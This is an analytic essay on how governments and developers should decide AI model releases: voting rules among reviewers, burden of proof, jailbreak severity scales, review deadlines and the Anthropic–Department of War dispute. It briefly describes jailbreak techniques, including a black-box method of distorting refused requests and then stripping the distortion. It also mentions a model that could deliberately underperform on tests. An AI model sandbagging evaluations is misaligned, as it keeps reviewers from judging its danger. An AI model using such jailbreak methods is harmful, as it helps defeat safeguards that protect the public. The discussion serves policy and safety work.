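Unsafe models make up a tenth of the total, and a single reviewer misses a fifth of them, so 2% of all models are wrongly released. If either of two reviewers can block a release, an unsafe model gets out only when both miss it, which happens with 4% of unsafe models. This cuts wrongful releases by four-fifths, to 0.4% of all models. But safe models must also pass both reviewers, and only 81% do, compared with 90% under a single reviewer, so wrongful blocks nearly double.

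A two-of-three vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer because the extra reviewers bring extra information, though they also have to be paid and their reviews take time. Adding vetoes is much less attractive. If five bodies each held a veto, about as many as worked on the return of Fable 5, they would wrongly block almost 37% of all models.

Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, warned of this problem in companies that let their technical, marketing and financial departments each veto new products. But the calculation assumes that all reviewers judge the same question equally well. If only one of three reviewers can recognize a biological danger, the other two could outvote that reviewer.

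Before a rocket launch, stations with different jobs report in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites this practice and calls for AI companies to likewise name the people who can stop a system. The launch rule works well if each station knows something the others don't and a delay does little harm. For AI releases, a reasonable compromise is a separate decision for each type of danger, made by majority vote among the reviewers who can assess it.

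Reviewers can also work one after another or at the same time. In the example, the first reviewer passes 83% of models, so reviewing in sequence saves the second reviewer only 17% of the work. If each reviewer has 30 days, reviewing in sequence doubles the longest possible wait to 60 days. Simultaneous review is better unless the second review is very expensive.

### What a split verdict means

With two reviewers, the two rules give different results only when one reviewer blocks a release and the other passes it. A legislator who chooses between the rules is therefore deciding in advance whether a split verdict blocks the release.

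In the example, the two reviewers disagree about 32% of unsafe models (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) and 18% of safe ones (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Safe models are nine times as common, so 16.2% of all models are safe with a split verdict and 3.2% are unsafe with a split verdict. The chance that a model with a split verdict is unsafe is therefore 3.2 / 19.4, or about 16.5%. It would be about 0.5% if both reviewers had passed the model and about 88% if both had blocked it.

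Blocking every such model stops about five safe models for each unsafe one. This is worthwhile if a wrongful release does more than about five times as much harm as a wrongful block.

This ratio depends heavily on how common unsafe models are. If only one in a hundred is unsafe, a split verdict means a 1.8% chance of danger, and blocking is justified only if a wrongful release is about 56 times as harmful as a wrongful block. Two officials can therefore accept the same test results and still disagree about the release. With a burden of proof written into law, they would know which way to decide.

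Sah's general rule for larger panels is to require the smallest number of approvals at which the expected benefit of going ahead becomes positive. With three reviewers and the original numbers, it is best to require two objections to block a release if a wrongful release is between about 0.6 and 23 times as bad as a wrongful block. Because that range is wide, a majority is a sensible choice for a legislator who is unsure how bad each error would be. For a model that might help someone kill thousands of people, the ratio could well be above 23, in which case one reviewer's objection should be enough to block release.

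### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Independence is the least realistic assumption in the example. Two agencies may run the same benchmark, try the same jailbreaks and receive the same version of the model from the developer. A model that deliberately underperformed in tests, as GPT-6 Astra could when told to, might fool both.

If two reviewers always make the same mistakes, their combined error rates are those of a single reviewer, whichever rule applies. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5 rather than 0 (independent), wrongful releases under either-may-block rise from 0.4% to 1.2%, and wrongful blocks fall from 17.1% to about 13%. A split verdict means the same as before but is rarer. Agreement to release is less reassuring, because the chance that a model is unsafe after both reviewers pass it rises from 0.5% to 1.5%.

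Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared mistakes among AI models that judge which of two answers is better. They estimate the effective number of independent judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

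GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together, the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

Using judges from different companies did not help in that study. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models share more errors, but it found a higher correlation between models from the same developer. So it is unclear how much a tester gains by switching to another company's model. These results apply most directly to testers who use AI to grade test results. They are only an analogy for government agencies, but a useful reason not to count each organization as a separate source of evidence.

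However, variety among judges is not always worth a loss of skill. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, which was better than the six frontier judges alone but worse than the 93.3% achieved by a panel of three frontier judges from different companies. A second reviewer is most valuable if it is competent and free to design its own tests.

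### When one reviewer has political motives

Suppose one reviewer in the original example also blocks 10% of models at random for political reasons. If either of two reviewers can block a release, wrongful blocks rise from 17.1% to 24.4% of all models, because nobody can overrule the political block. If two of three must agree, wrongful blocks rise only from 2.5% to about 4%, because a political block then succeeds only when another reviewer mistakenly blocks the same model.

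This protection works only if the reviewers answer to different people. CAISI and the NSA both work under the president. If a president got two of three reviewers to block the same 10% of models, wrongful blocks would reach about 11%, even with majority voting.

Political pressure can also favor release, and several vetoes defend well against it. If one of two reviewers approves 10% of models without regard to safety, and either can block a release, wrongful releases rise only from 0.4% to 0.56%. A legislator has reason to add vetoes if the main fear is that the White House will rush models out, but should prefer a majority vote if the main fear is that it will punish companies.

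Political control also changes what a unanimous vote means. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, had a rule that a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict. Dewan argues in *When Consensus Acquits* that this makes sense if a ruler may control the court, because a controlled court convicts unanimously whether or not the defendant is guilty. A single dissent suggests that the judges voted freely.

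The effect can be large even if such control is rare. If in 5% of cases somebody orders all three reviewers in the example to block regardless of safety, the chance that a unanimously blocked model is unsafe falls from 98% to 54%. That is lower than the 61% chance for a model blocked by two votes to one.

Releasing a model because everyone had voted against it would be reckless, and a president who knew of such a rule could try to arrange one dissent. The Sanhedrin also had its junior judges vote first, before they could defer to senior ones, and this practice is easier to copy. AI reviewers could record their findings before seeing anyone else's.

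### Several developers and several governments

So far the reviewers have all been judging one developer's model. But several developers may be able to release models with the same dangerous capability, and a release by any one of them makes that capability available. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow only its own work.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that letting each developer decide alone leads to too many releases, even if everyone wants only what is good for the world. Suppose that N developers could each release a capability whose true value to the world, V, is negative. Each developer estimates V with an independent random error and releases if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that the error is below x, a single developer holds back with probability F(−V).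 The chance that at least one releases is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ, which rises as N grows.

For example, if the errors are normally distributed and V is one standard deviation below zero, a lone developer releases by mistake 16% of the time. With several developers, the most optimistic one in effect decides for everyone, so the chance of a mistaken release rises to about 50% with four developers and 58% with five, roughly the number at the frontier today.

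The calculation best fits the publication of weights, which can't be undone. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the problem is milder for reversible actions. Unlike the well-meaning people in the calculation, developers earn money from a release. Their mistakes can also spread if one company's release of a dangerous model prompts another to follow, as OpenAI's 2025 framework allows.

One remedy is for each developer to be more cautious than it would be alone. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four developers should release only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. That is a lot to ask of competing companies. A majority vote among the developers would also work, but competitors who vote on one another's products may face antitrust problems. Letting one person decide, even someone chosen arbitrarily, would also remove the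 bias toward release, because only that person's error would count. A single government veto over all domestic developers has the same advantage, but everyone would depend on one reviewer's judgment.

The opposite error becomes more likely when several governments can each block a release. If V is one standard deviation above zero and five governments each have a worldwide veto, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks the model is again 58%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

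Most governments cannot yet block a model worldwide. The European Commission can block one only in the EU market, although the United States did get Fable 5 taken offline everywhere. Across borders, the bias toward release is still the larger problem, because the country with the most favorable view of a model can allow its release. A treaty that gave every major government a worldwide veto would instead create a bias against release. Majority voting would be more balanced, but a government might refuse to accept being outvoted on a question of national security.

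Another objection to suppressing unilateral action is that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. A forum post titled *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have had too much deference to begin with. The objection is a good reason not to grant vetoes over ordinary products, but it is weaker for the weights of a dangerous model, because one mistake could do severe and permanent harm.

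### Strategic votes and learning after release

Reviewers may change their behavior when the rule changes. Sah and Stiglitz found that a reviewer should set a lower bar for approval if someone else must also approve. Suppose two reviewers with vetoes each relax and block only 60% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. Together they produce 1.6% wrongful releases and 8.8% wrongful blocks, which is hardly better than the single strict reviewer in the table, so much of the apparent benefit of a second veto would be gone.

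A reviewer may even vote against the evidence of their own tests. If both must approve, one reviewer's vote matters only when the other approves, and that approval is a sign that the model is safe. In the example, a reviewer whose own tests pointed to danger would then calculate a 16.5% chance that the model was unsafe. If this reviewer thought a wrongful release was only three times as bad as a wrongful block, it would be rational to approve.

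*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that, because of such reasoning, requiring a unanimous vote to convict can make both errors more likely, and that larger juries may convict more innocent people. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Under the unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, as predicted, but the groups' decisions did not fully match the theory.

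The result also assumes that jurors cannot talk to each other. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) gives conditions under which jurors vote honestly if they can communicate or if a mistrial is possible, and unanimity then works better than any other rule. Reviewers should therefore each record an initial finding, then discuss their evidence before the final vote.

A developer can also resubmit a rejected model. If a single reviewer judged an unchanged unsafe model afresh each time, the model's chance of passing at least once would rise from 20% after one attempt to 49% after three. A rule should require a material change or new evidence before a second review.

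All these calculations treat a release as a single, final decision. In a staged release, reviewers can learn from what the first users do and correct a mistake while that is still easy, which makes it easier to justify going ahead after a split verdict. Reviewers can't do this once the weights are published. A law could therefore require a majority to block access for partners but let any one qualified reviewer block the publication of weights.

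## What must be shown to block a release, and by when

A law can prevent some disputes like the one over Fable 5 by settling in advance who has to prove what, how much danger is too much, and what happens to the model if the reviewers run out of time.

### The burden of proof

The side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about frontier models is often inconclusive because testers can try only a tiny fraction of what millions of users will try.

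NASA's decision to launch the shuttle *Challenger* shows what can happen when the burden of proof falls on the people who object. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA to postpone the next morning's launch. They feared that near-freezing weather would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, and let hot gas escape. The seals had never been colder than 53°F at launch, and the engineers did not want to go below that. NASA managers attacked their evidence. Thiokol's executives asked for a break to talk privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then withdrew its objection. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

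The engineer Roger Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, that his side had to prove beyond doubt that the flight was unsafe. In an ordinary flight review, engineers had to prove that it was safe. The commission's 1986 report also shows how the burden of proof affects which data people look for. Heat had damaged the seals on three of the 20 flights with seals at 66°F or warmer, and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. The discussion the night before the launch centered on the flights with damage, which on their own show no clear link between temperature and damage. If NASA's managers had needed to prove that the launch was safe, they would have had to point to earlier flights in such cold, and there were none.

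In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the managers were following NASA's normal practice of demanding numbers, and that the engineers' case had real gaps. If she is right, more careful managers might have made the same decision under the same practice, so the rule about the burden of proof matters more.

In June 2026 officials reportedly made the opposite mistake by demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer can meet that demand. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published that month by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If the law requires absolute proof, whichever side has to provide it will lose. Anthropic could not prove that its safeguards would never fail, just as Thiokol's engineers could not prove that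 the seals would fail.

A better rule would require the developer to pass a finite list of tests before release. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, has published such a minimum standard. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), its researchers ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. Such a test gives a pass or fail result that both sides can check. A reviewer who still wants to block a model that passes should have to name a specific danger and give evidence for it.

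The developer should first have to show that its model is safe, because it has the model, the staff and the money to test it. If the government had to prove danger from the start, a developer would gain by testing less. American drug law likewise requires the manufacturer to show that a drug is safe and effective, rather than requiring the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to show that it is harmful. The case for putting the burden on the government is stronger after release, because customers already depend on the model and real use has produced some evidence. But a developer that concealed test results should still bear the burden.

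A statute also has to specify how strong the evidence must be. Let R be the harm of a wrongful release divided by the harm of a wrongful block. Blocking does less harm on average when the probability that the model is unsafe is above 1/(1 + R). That threshold is 50% if R is 1, 10% if R is 9, and 1% if R is 99. The usual standard in American civil cases is a probability above 50%, so a legislator who copies it into an AI law is, probably unintentionally, treating the two errors as equally harmful.

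### Zero risk, a fixed threshold or added risk

The probability that a model is "unsafe" means little until the law defines the word. For example, Anthropic described the jailbreak in Amazon's report as a narrow one that let users get the model to find several software flaws, which weaker models could also find. Whether such a jailbreak makes a model unsafe depends on the legal definition.

| Standard | Verdict on the narrow jailbreak | Main weakness |
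|---|---|---|
| Zero risk | Block, because the safeguards failed | Every model has some jailbreak, so no model could go out |
| Fixed threshold for the underlying model | Block if the model without safeguards is above the threshold | A small hole counts as much as a large one |
| Fixed threshold for what users can get from the model | Allow, unless the jailbreak gives help above the threshold | Testers must predict how far attackers can widen the hole |
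| Risk added beyond existing models | Allow, because weaker models find the same flaws | The comparison becomes more lenient as models improve |

**Zero risk.** AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Two months earlier, AISI had developed a jailbreaking method that needs no access to a model's internal workings. The attacker starts with a batch of harmful requests that the model refuses and distorts them until some get through. The attacker then gradually removes the distortion, adjusting the attack text to keep the share that gets through high, until the undistorted requests work.

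A zero-risk standard would also penalize cautious developers. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a harmful request would have to look very innocent to get through. It classes a jailbreak as minor if it unlocks only requests within this safety margin, and it put all the Fable jailbreaks reported by the end of June in that group. A developer with no safety margin would have allowed the same requests, so they would not have counted as jailbreaks.

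**A fixed threshold.** Developers already use thresholds in their own rules. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a framework that covers advanced cyber threats. A model that reaches a capability threshold gets more scrutiny or stronger safeguards. But the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that these thresholds can be difficult to set and test for cyber risks.

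The law must also specify whether the threshold applies to the model with or without its safeguards. The official who told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos was thinking of the underlying model, while Anthropic was thinking of what a user could get out of Fable with its safeguards in place. A rule could use the model's capabilities without safeguards to decide whether it needs a full review, and its capabilities with safeguards to decide whether it may be released.

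**Added risk.** Comparing a model with what attackers already have avoids pointless blocks, but it can allow the total danger to grow without limit. Suppose a reviewer approves any model that gives attackers at most 10% more help than the best one already available. After eight successive releases at this limit, attackers have more than twice as much help as at the start. A mistaken release also raises the baseline, because every later developer can cite it as help attackers already have.

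The choice of baseline also matters for safeguards. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. If the reviewer used the weakest safeguards on the market as the baseline, Anthropic and OpenAI could remove most of theirs and still pass. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, developers usually compare a model with their own previous version, which can show that safeguards have improved without showing that they are good enough. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described the choice of baseline as an open question.

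### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of a scale it was developing with partners in Project Glasswing for rating cyber jailbreaks. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A rater adds up scores on four measures.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused. Output full of false alarms scores lower, because the attacker still needs the expertise to sort it.
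- Breadth is the number of different targets and types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work and that a trusted researcher has kept confidential scores 0.

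If the capability gain is 0, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise the total gives a provisional level, which a rater may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it, such as a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that a public prompt that removes safeguards across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, the top level, while getting a model to reproduce a tutorial example of a database attack rates CJS-0.

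The bypass in Amazon's report is a good test of the scale because the two sides disagreed about it so sharply.

| Measure | On Anthropic's account | On the officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models found the same flaws | Probably 4: the bypass opened the full cyber abilities of the stronger model |
| Breadth | Not needed | High: many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Not needed | High: a simple request was enough |
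| Discoverability | Not needed | Low while the report was confidential, high once the method was public |
| Result | CJS-0 | At or near the top |

Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the prompt was just "fix this code", so an attacker would have needed hardly any skill. Almost the whole disagreement is therefore about capability gain, which testers can measure. They could give the same unfamiliar software to Fable with the bypass and to several weaker models, then count the real flaws and false alarms from each. Anthropic's published comparison shows that weaker models could find the reported flaws, but it does not give their success rates. If Fable found them every time and Kimi K2.7 found them once in fifty attempts, the gain would be above zero.

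Anthropic also uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, to show how a rating changes over time. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have given attackers something very valuable, but one that finds it today rates CJS-0 because every scanner detects it.

This is a sensible reason to lower a rating, but the same rule would also lower it if several new models could all find an unknown, unpatched flaw. The danger from Log4Shell fell because defenders learned what to fix, while in the second case the danger has risen. A law could let better defenses lower the rating, but treat a rival's equally dangerous model as a reason to review that model too. If the rival's weights are already public, the reviewer should record that the danger is high and that a block would not reduce it, instead of rating the danger as zero.

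### Who should write and apply the scale

The most obvious objection to the scale is that Anthropic wrote it weeks after losing access to its customers over a jailbreak that looks trivial under the scale. Techzine describes the scale as part of a bid to write the industry's rulebook, although it agrees with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most. Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities and would prefer an independent standards body. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of one candidate, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, so its recommendation isn't neutral either.

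Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, writes from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but dispute the severity and decide alone how quickly to update their safeguards. Who applies the severity scale may therefore matter more than how it is worded. Anthropic's draft does not specify who may raise a rating above the provisional level.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar scale. It has wider backing because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum, but the people who wrote it still represent the companies whose models it will rate. Each measure runs from 0 to 3, and capability gain limits how far the other measures can move the result in either direction, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. This prevents a widely known but nearly useless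 trick from getting a high rating. The forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then, so a legislator should not write version 1.0 into law.

Anthropic's scale also omits some information a reviewer needs. CNAS would rate a jailbreak's depth, meaning whether it works for one reply, a whole conversation or a long task the model performs on its own. Resilient Cyber adds that the same technique is much more dangerous against a model that can operate a company's computers than against a customer service chatbot.

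It also warns against turning a severity score directly into an order. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as a precedent, rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and federal agencies used it for years to decide what to patch first. CISA has since replaced that approach with one that can account for whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. A jailbreak rating should likewise be one piece of evidence for a decision. Neither company's scale covers biological or chemical weapons, so a reviewer would need something else for those.

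### Deadlines and default rules

Most of the American plans set a deadline, but a deadline means little without a rule for what happens if it passes without a decision. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), through which several federal departments review foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, is a useful comparison because it also relies on secret intelligence.

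| Process | Time limit | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days of access before the first partner release | The developer may proceed |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | The developer may proceed |
| OpenAI's plan | For Congress to set | The developer may proceed without penalty |
| CFIUS | 45 days for review and 45 for investigation, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | An unresolved case goes to the president, who has 15 days |
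| FDA | Usually 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs | The drug stays off the market |

Under OpenAI's June 2026 plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models but could not block their release. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, and developers would publish CAISI's findings and their own response. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized the plan for depending on CAISI's capacity. It suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI is late, instead of automatic permission to release.

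Even with an extension, a developer that knew its model would go out on day 60 could gain by answering questions slowly. CFIUS partly addresses this by starting its clock only when it accepts the companies' notice as complete, and it can reject a notice if they fail to answer its questions in time. An AI law could start the clock when the reviewer has the near-final model, its safeguards and the developer's test results, and pause it while the reviewer waits for the developer's answers. The reviewer should have only a few days to decide whether a submission is complete, because otherwise it could delay the start indefinitely.

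Companies can restart the CFIUS clock by withdrawing a notice, with the committee's permission, and filing it again. They often do so when they would otherwise be refused. Nippon Steel refiled its bid for U.S. Steel in September 2024. The committee could not reach a consensus by December and sent the case to President Biden, who blocked the deal in January 2025. Trump ordered a new review and allowed a revised deal that June. Sending unresolved cases to the president avoids both automatic approval and an endless wait, but it gives the hardest decisions to the most political official.

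What happens when the reviewer misses the deadline should probably depend on the type of release. If the release is to a small group of vetted partners, the developer could go ahead, because it can cut off access later. For a public launch on the developer's own computers, it seems fair to give the reviewer one extension, with written reasons. Publishing weights should wait for an actual decision, since nobody can reverse it. Reviewers would then have some time pressure for most releases, without the risk that a staff shortage makes a dangerous model permanently available.

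### What deadlines did to drug reviews

Deadlines can also affect the quality of a review. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency agreed to targets for how quickly it would decide on applications. A missed deadline counted against those targets but did not put the drug on the market.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compares new drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. Approvals bunched up before the deadlines, and the drugs approved then had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). They also had 4.4 times the odds of getting a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind (1.2 to 20.5), and 3.3 times the odds of the manufacturer later discontinuing at least one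 form of the drug (1.5 to 7.5).

The intervals are wide because few drugs had such problems, so a handful of misclassified cases could change the results considerably. FDA staff wrote to the journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own figures did not support the finding. The researchers corrected their data, reran the analysis and stood by their conclusion, but the original odds ratios are no longer safe to quote as precise estimates.

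In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines might cut short the discussion at the end of a review. If the pattern arose only because difficult drugs take longer and so reach the deadline more often, drugs approved after the deadline should have had at least as many problems.

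Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, offer evidence that does not depend on the 1992 deadlines. Drug approvals in several countries rose in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and the drugs approved then had more reports of serious side effects. Difficult applications are unlikely to cluster at these times, so hurried work is the more plausible explanation.

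This does not prove that the FDA should have taken as long as it liked. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under the 1992 law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe was 56,000 years.

AI reviewers would face much shorter deadlines, so the pressure could be worse. If release is the default, leaving tests unfinished has the same result as approving a model in a hurry, because the model is released either way. A law should therefore let reviewers report which tests they did not finish and extend the deadline for those tests alone. A model released with unfinished tests could start with fewer users or closer monitoring.

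But a longer review would not find every problem, as Amazon's report on Fable showed after thousands of hours of testing. AI reviewers have an advantage over the FDA because a developer can change a model's safeguards within days on every computer it controls. Some of the money for a longer review would be well spent on testing after release.

### Suspending a model after release

An official who discovers a serious danger after release may have to act before the evidence is complete. The law can allow this if it limits what the official can order and how long the order lasts. Lutnick's June letter lacked such limits.

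The trigger should be a written finding that identifies the dangerous capability, the evidence that people can access it, and the harm that could follow before an ordinary review ended. A high jailbreak rating would support such a finding but should not be enough alone. The official should also have to explain why a smaller step would not work. CNAS lists steps ranging from patching the jailbreak, to limiting access to users with a verified identity, to a public shutdown. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to start on preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity, so an official could first give the developer a few hours to start on them. If attackers are already using the jailbreak against a power grid, a few hours may be too long.

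Temporary restraining orders in American courts offer a model for the time limit. A federal judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it normally lapses within 14 days, and the judge needs good cause to extend it for a similar period. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order and a final one could together last 135 days, which is longer than Anthropic took to replace Fable 5. A suspension that long could cover most of a model's commercial life.

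The bill's 45-day limit on provisional orders would not have brought Fable back sooner either, because the model was offline for only 19 days. A requirement to state the problem and the fix would have helped Anthropic more. A first suspension of 14 days would give CAISI time to reproduce a jailbreak and test the developer's fix. To renew the order, the official should have to produce test results that were not available at the start, or show that the developer refused to cooperate. The order should end early if the developer's fix passes the test the official named.

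## What to do when the government and the developer disagree

Clear standards and deadlines would prevent some disputes, but two competent teams can still get different results from the same model, and officials and developers sometimes disagree about questions that no test can settle. A law on releases should cover four kinds of disagreement and specify what happens to the model during each one.

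| Disagreement | Example | The model in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| The government wants to stop a release that the developer wants | Fable 5 | Current users keep it, but nobody new gets it |
| The government wants more access or looser safeguards than the developer will grant | Claude at the Department of War | The agency keeps its existing terms until it changes supplier; the public release goes ahead |
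| The government's testers and its decision-makers differ | The FAA after the first 737 MAX crash | The next stage waits a few days for written reasons if the testers found a danger |
| Two governments differ | The White House request concerning AISI | Each government decides for its own country; publication of the weights waits for a fixed period |

If the government objects to a release, the rollout can be frozen at its current stage, which is usually easy to undo. The developer loses some sales, but existing customers keep their service and the number of possible attackers stops growing. A freeze works best between the partner stage and the public launch. It helps much less once a model is public, as Fable was when Amazon reported its bypass, because an attacker may already have an account. An official who wants to cut off existing users should have to make a written emergency finding.

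A government may want access to a model to test it or to use it. If the law requires a test and the developer won't give testers the version they need, the review period should not start. If an agency wants the model for its own work, a dispute over terms does not justify keeping it from the public.

Decision-makers can overrule their own testers. If the testers found a danger and the decision-maker wants to release anyway, a delay of a few days does little harm and gives time to write down why. If the testers found nothing, the release should stay on schedule unless the decision-maker has evidence the testers lacked, such as secret intelligence about an attacker. Something like this may have happened in June. Sexton notes that Amazon's warning reached officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations of Fable. It is unclear whether CAISI's testers agreed with the order that followed.

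A developer's home government may want a head start on foreign testers so that it can patch its own systems. In September, Anthropic announced that it was coordinating with the US government to give foreign partners access to Mythos 5.1 "as quickly as possible" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Any such head start should have an end date. Published weights become available in every country at once, so a foreign government that objects to their release should first have a fixed period to present its evidence.

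### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

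On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that these concerns were understandable but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put defense orders first, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Rita Lin, the judge in the California case, later pointed out that the supply chain threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the threat to use the Act treated it as essential to national security.

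That month the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the two sides disagreed mainly about who sets the limits.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defense. The military had six months to switch. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, relying on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. In it, Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party" that might disable or alter Claude during a war. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and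 wrote that they were "very close here".

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27 Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She set aside the designation under that law, the order to contractors and the steps agencies had taken to carry out Trump's ban, but said the department could choose another vendor.

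The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, covering the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. In April the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to pause the designation under this act. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

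On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Judge Gregory Katsas read "manipulate" to include training a model to decline certain tasks, whatever the developer's motive. He found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, since it had kept working with Anthropic through years of public advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant hostile or deceptive acts. The article warns that, on the majority's reading, a software company could count as a risk merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

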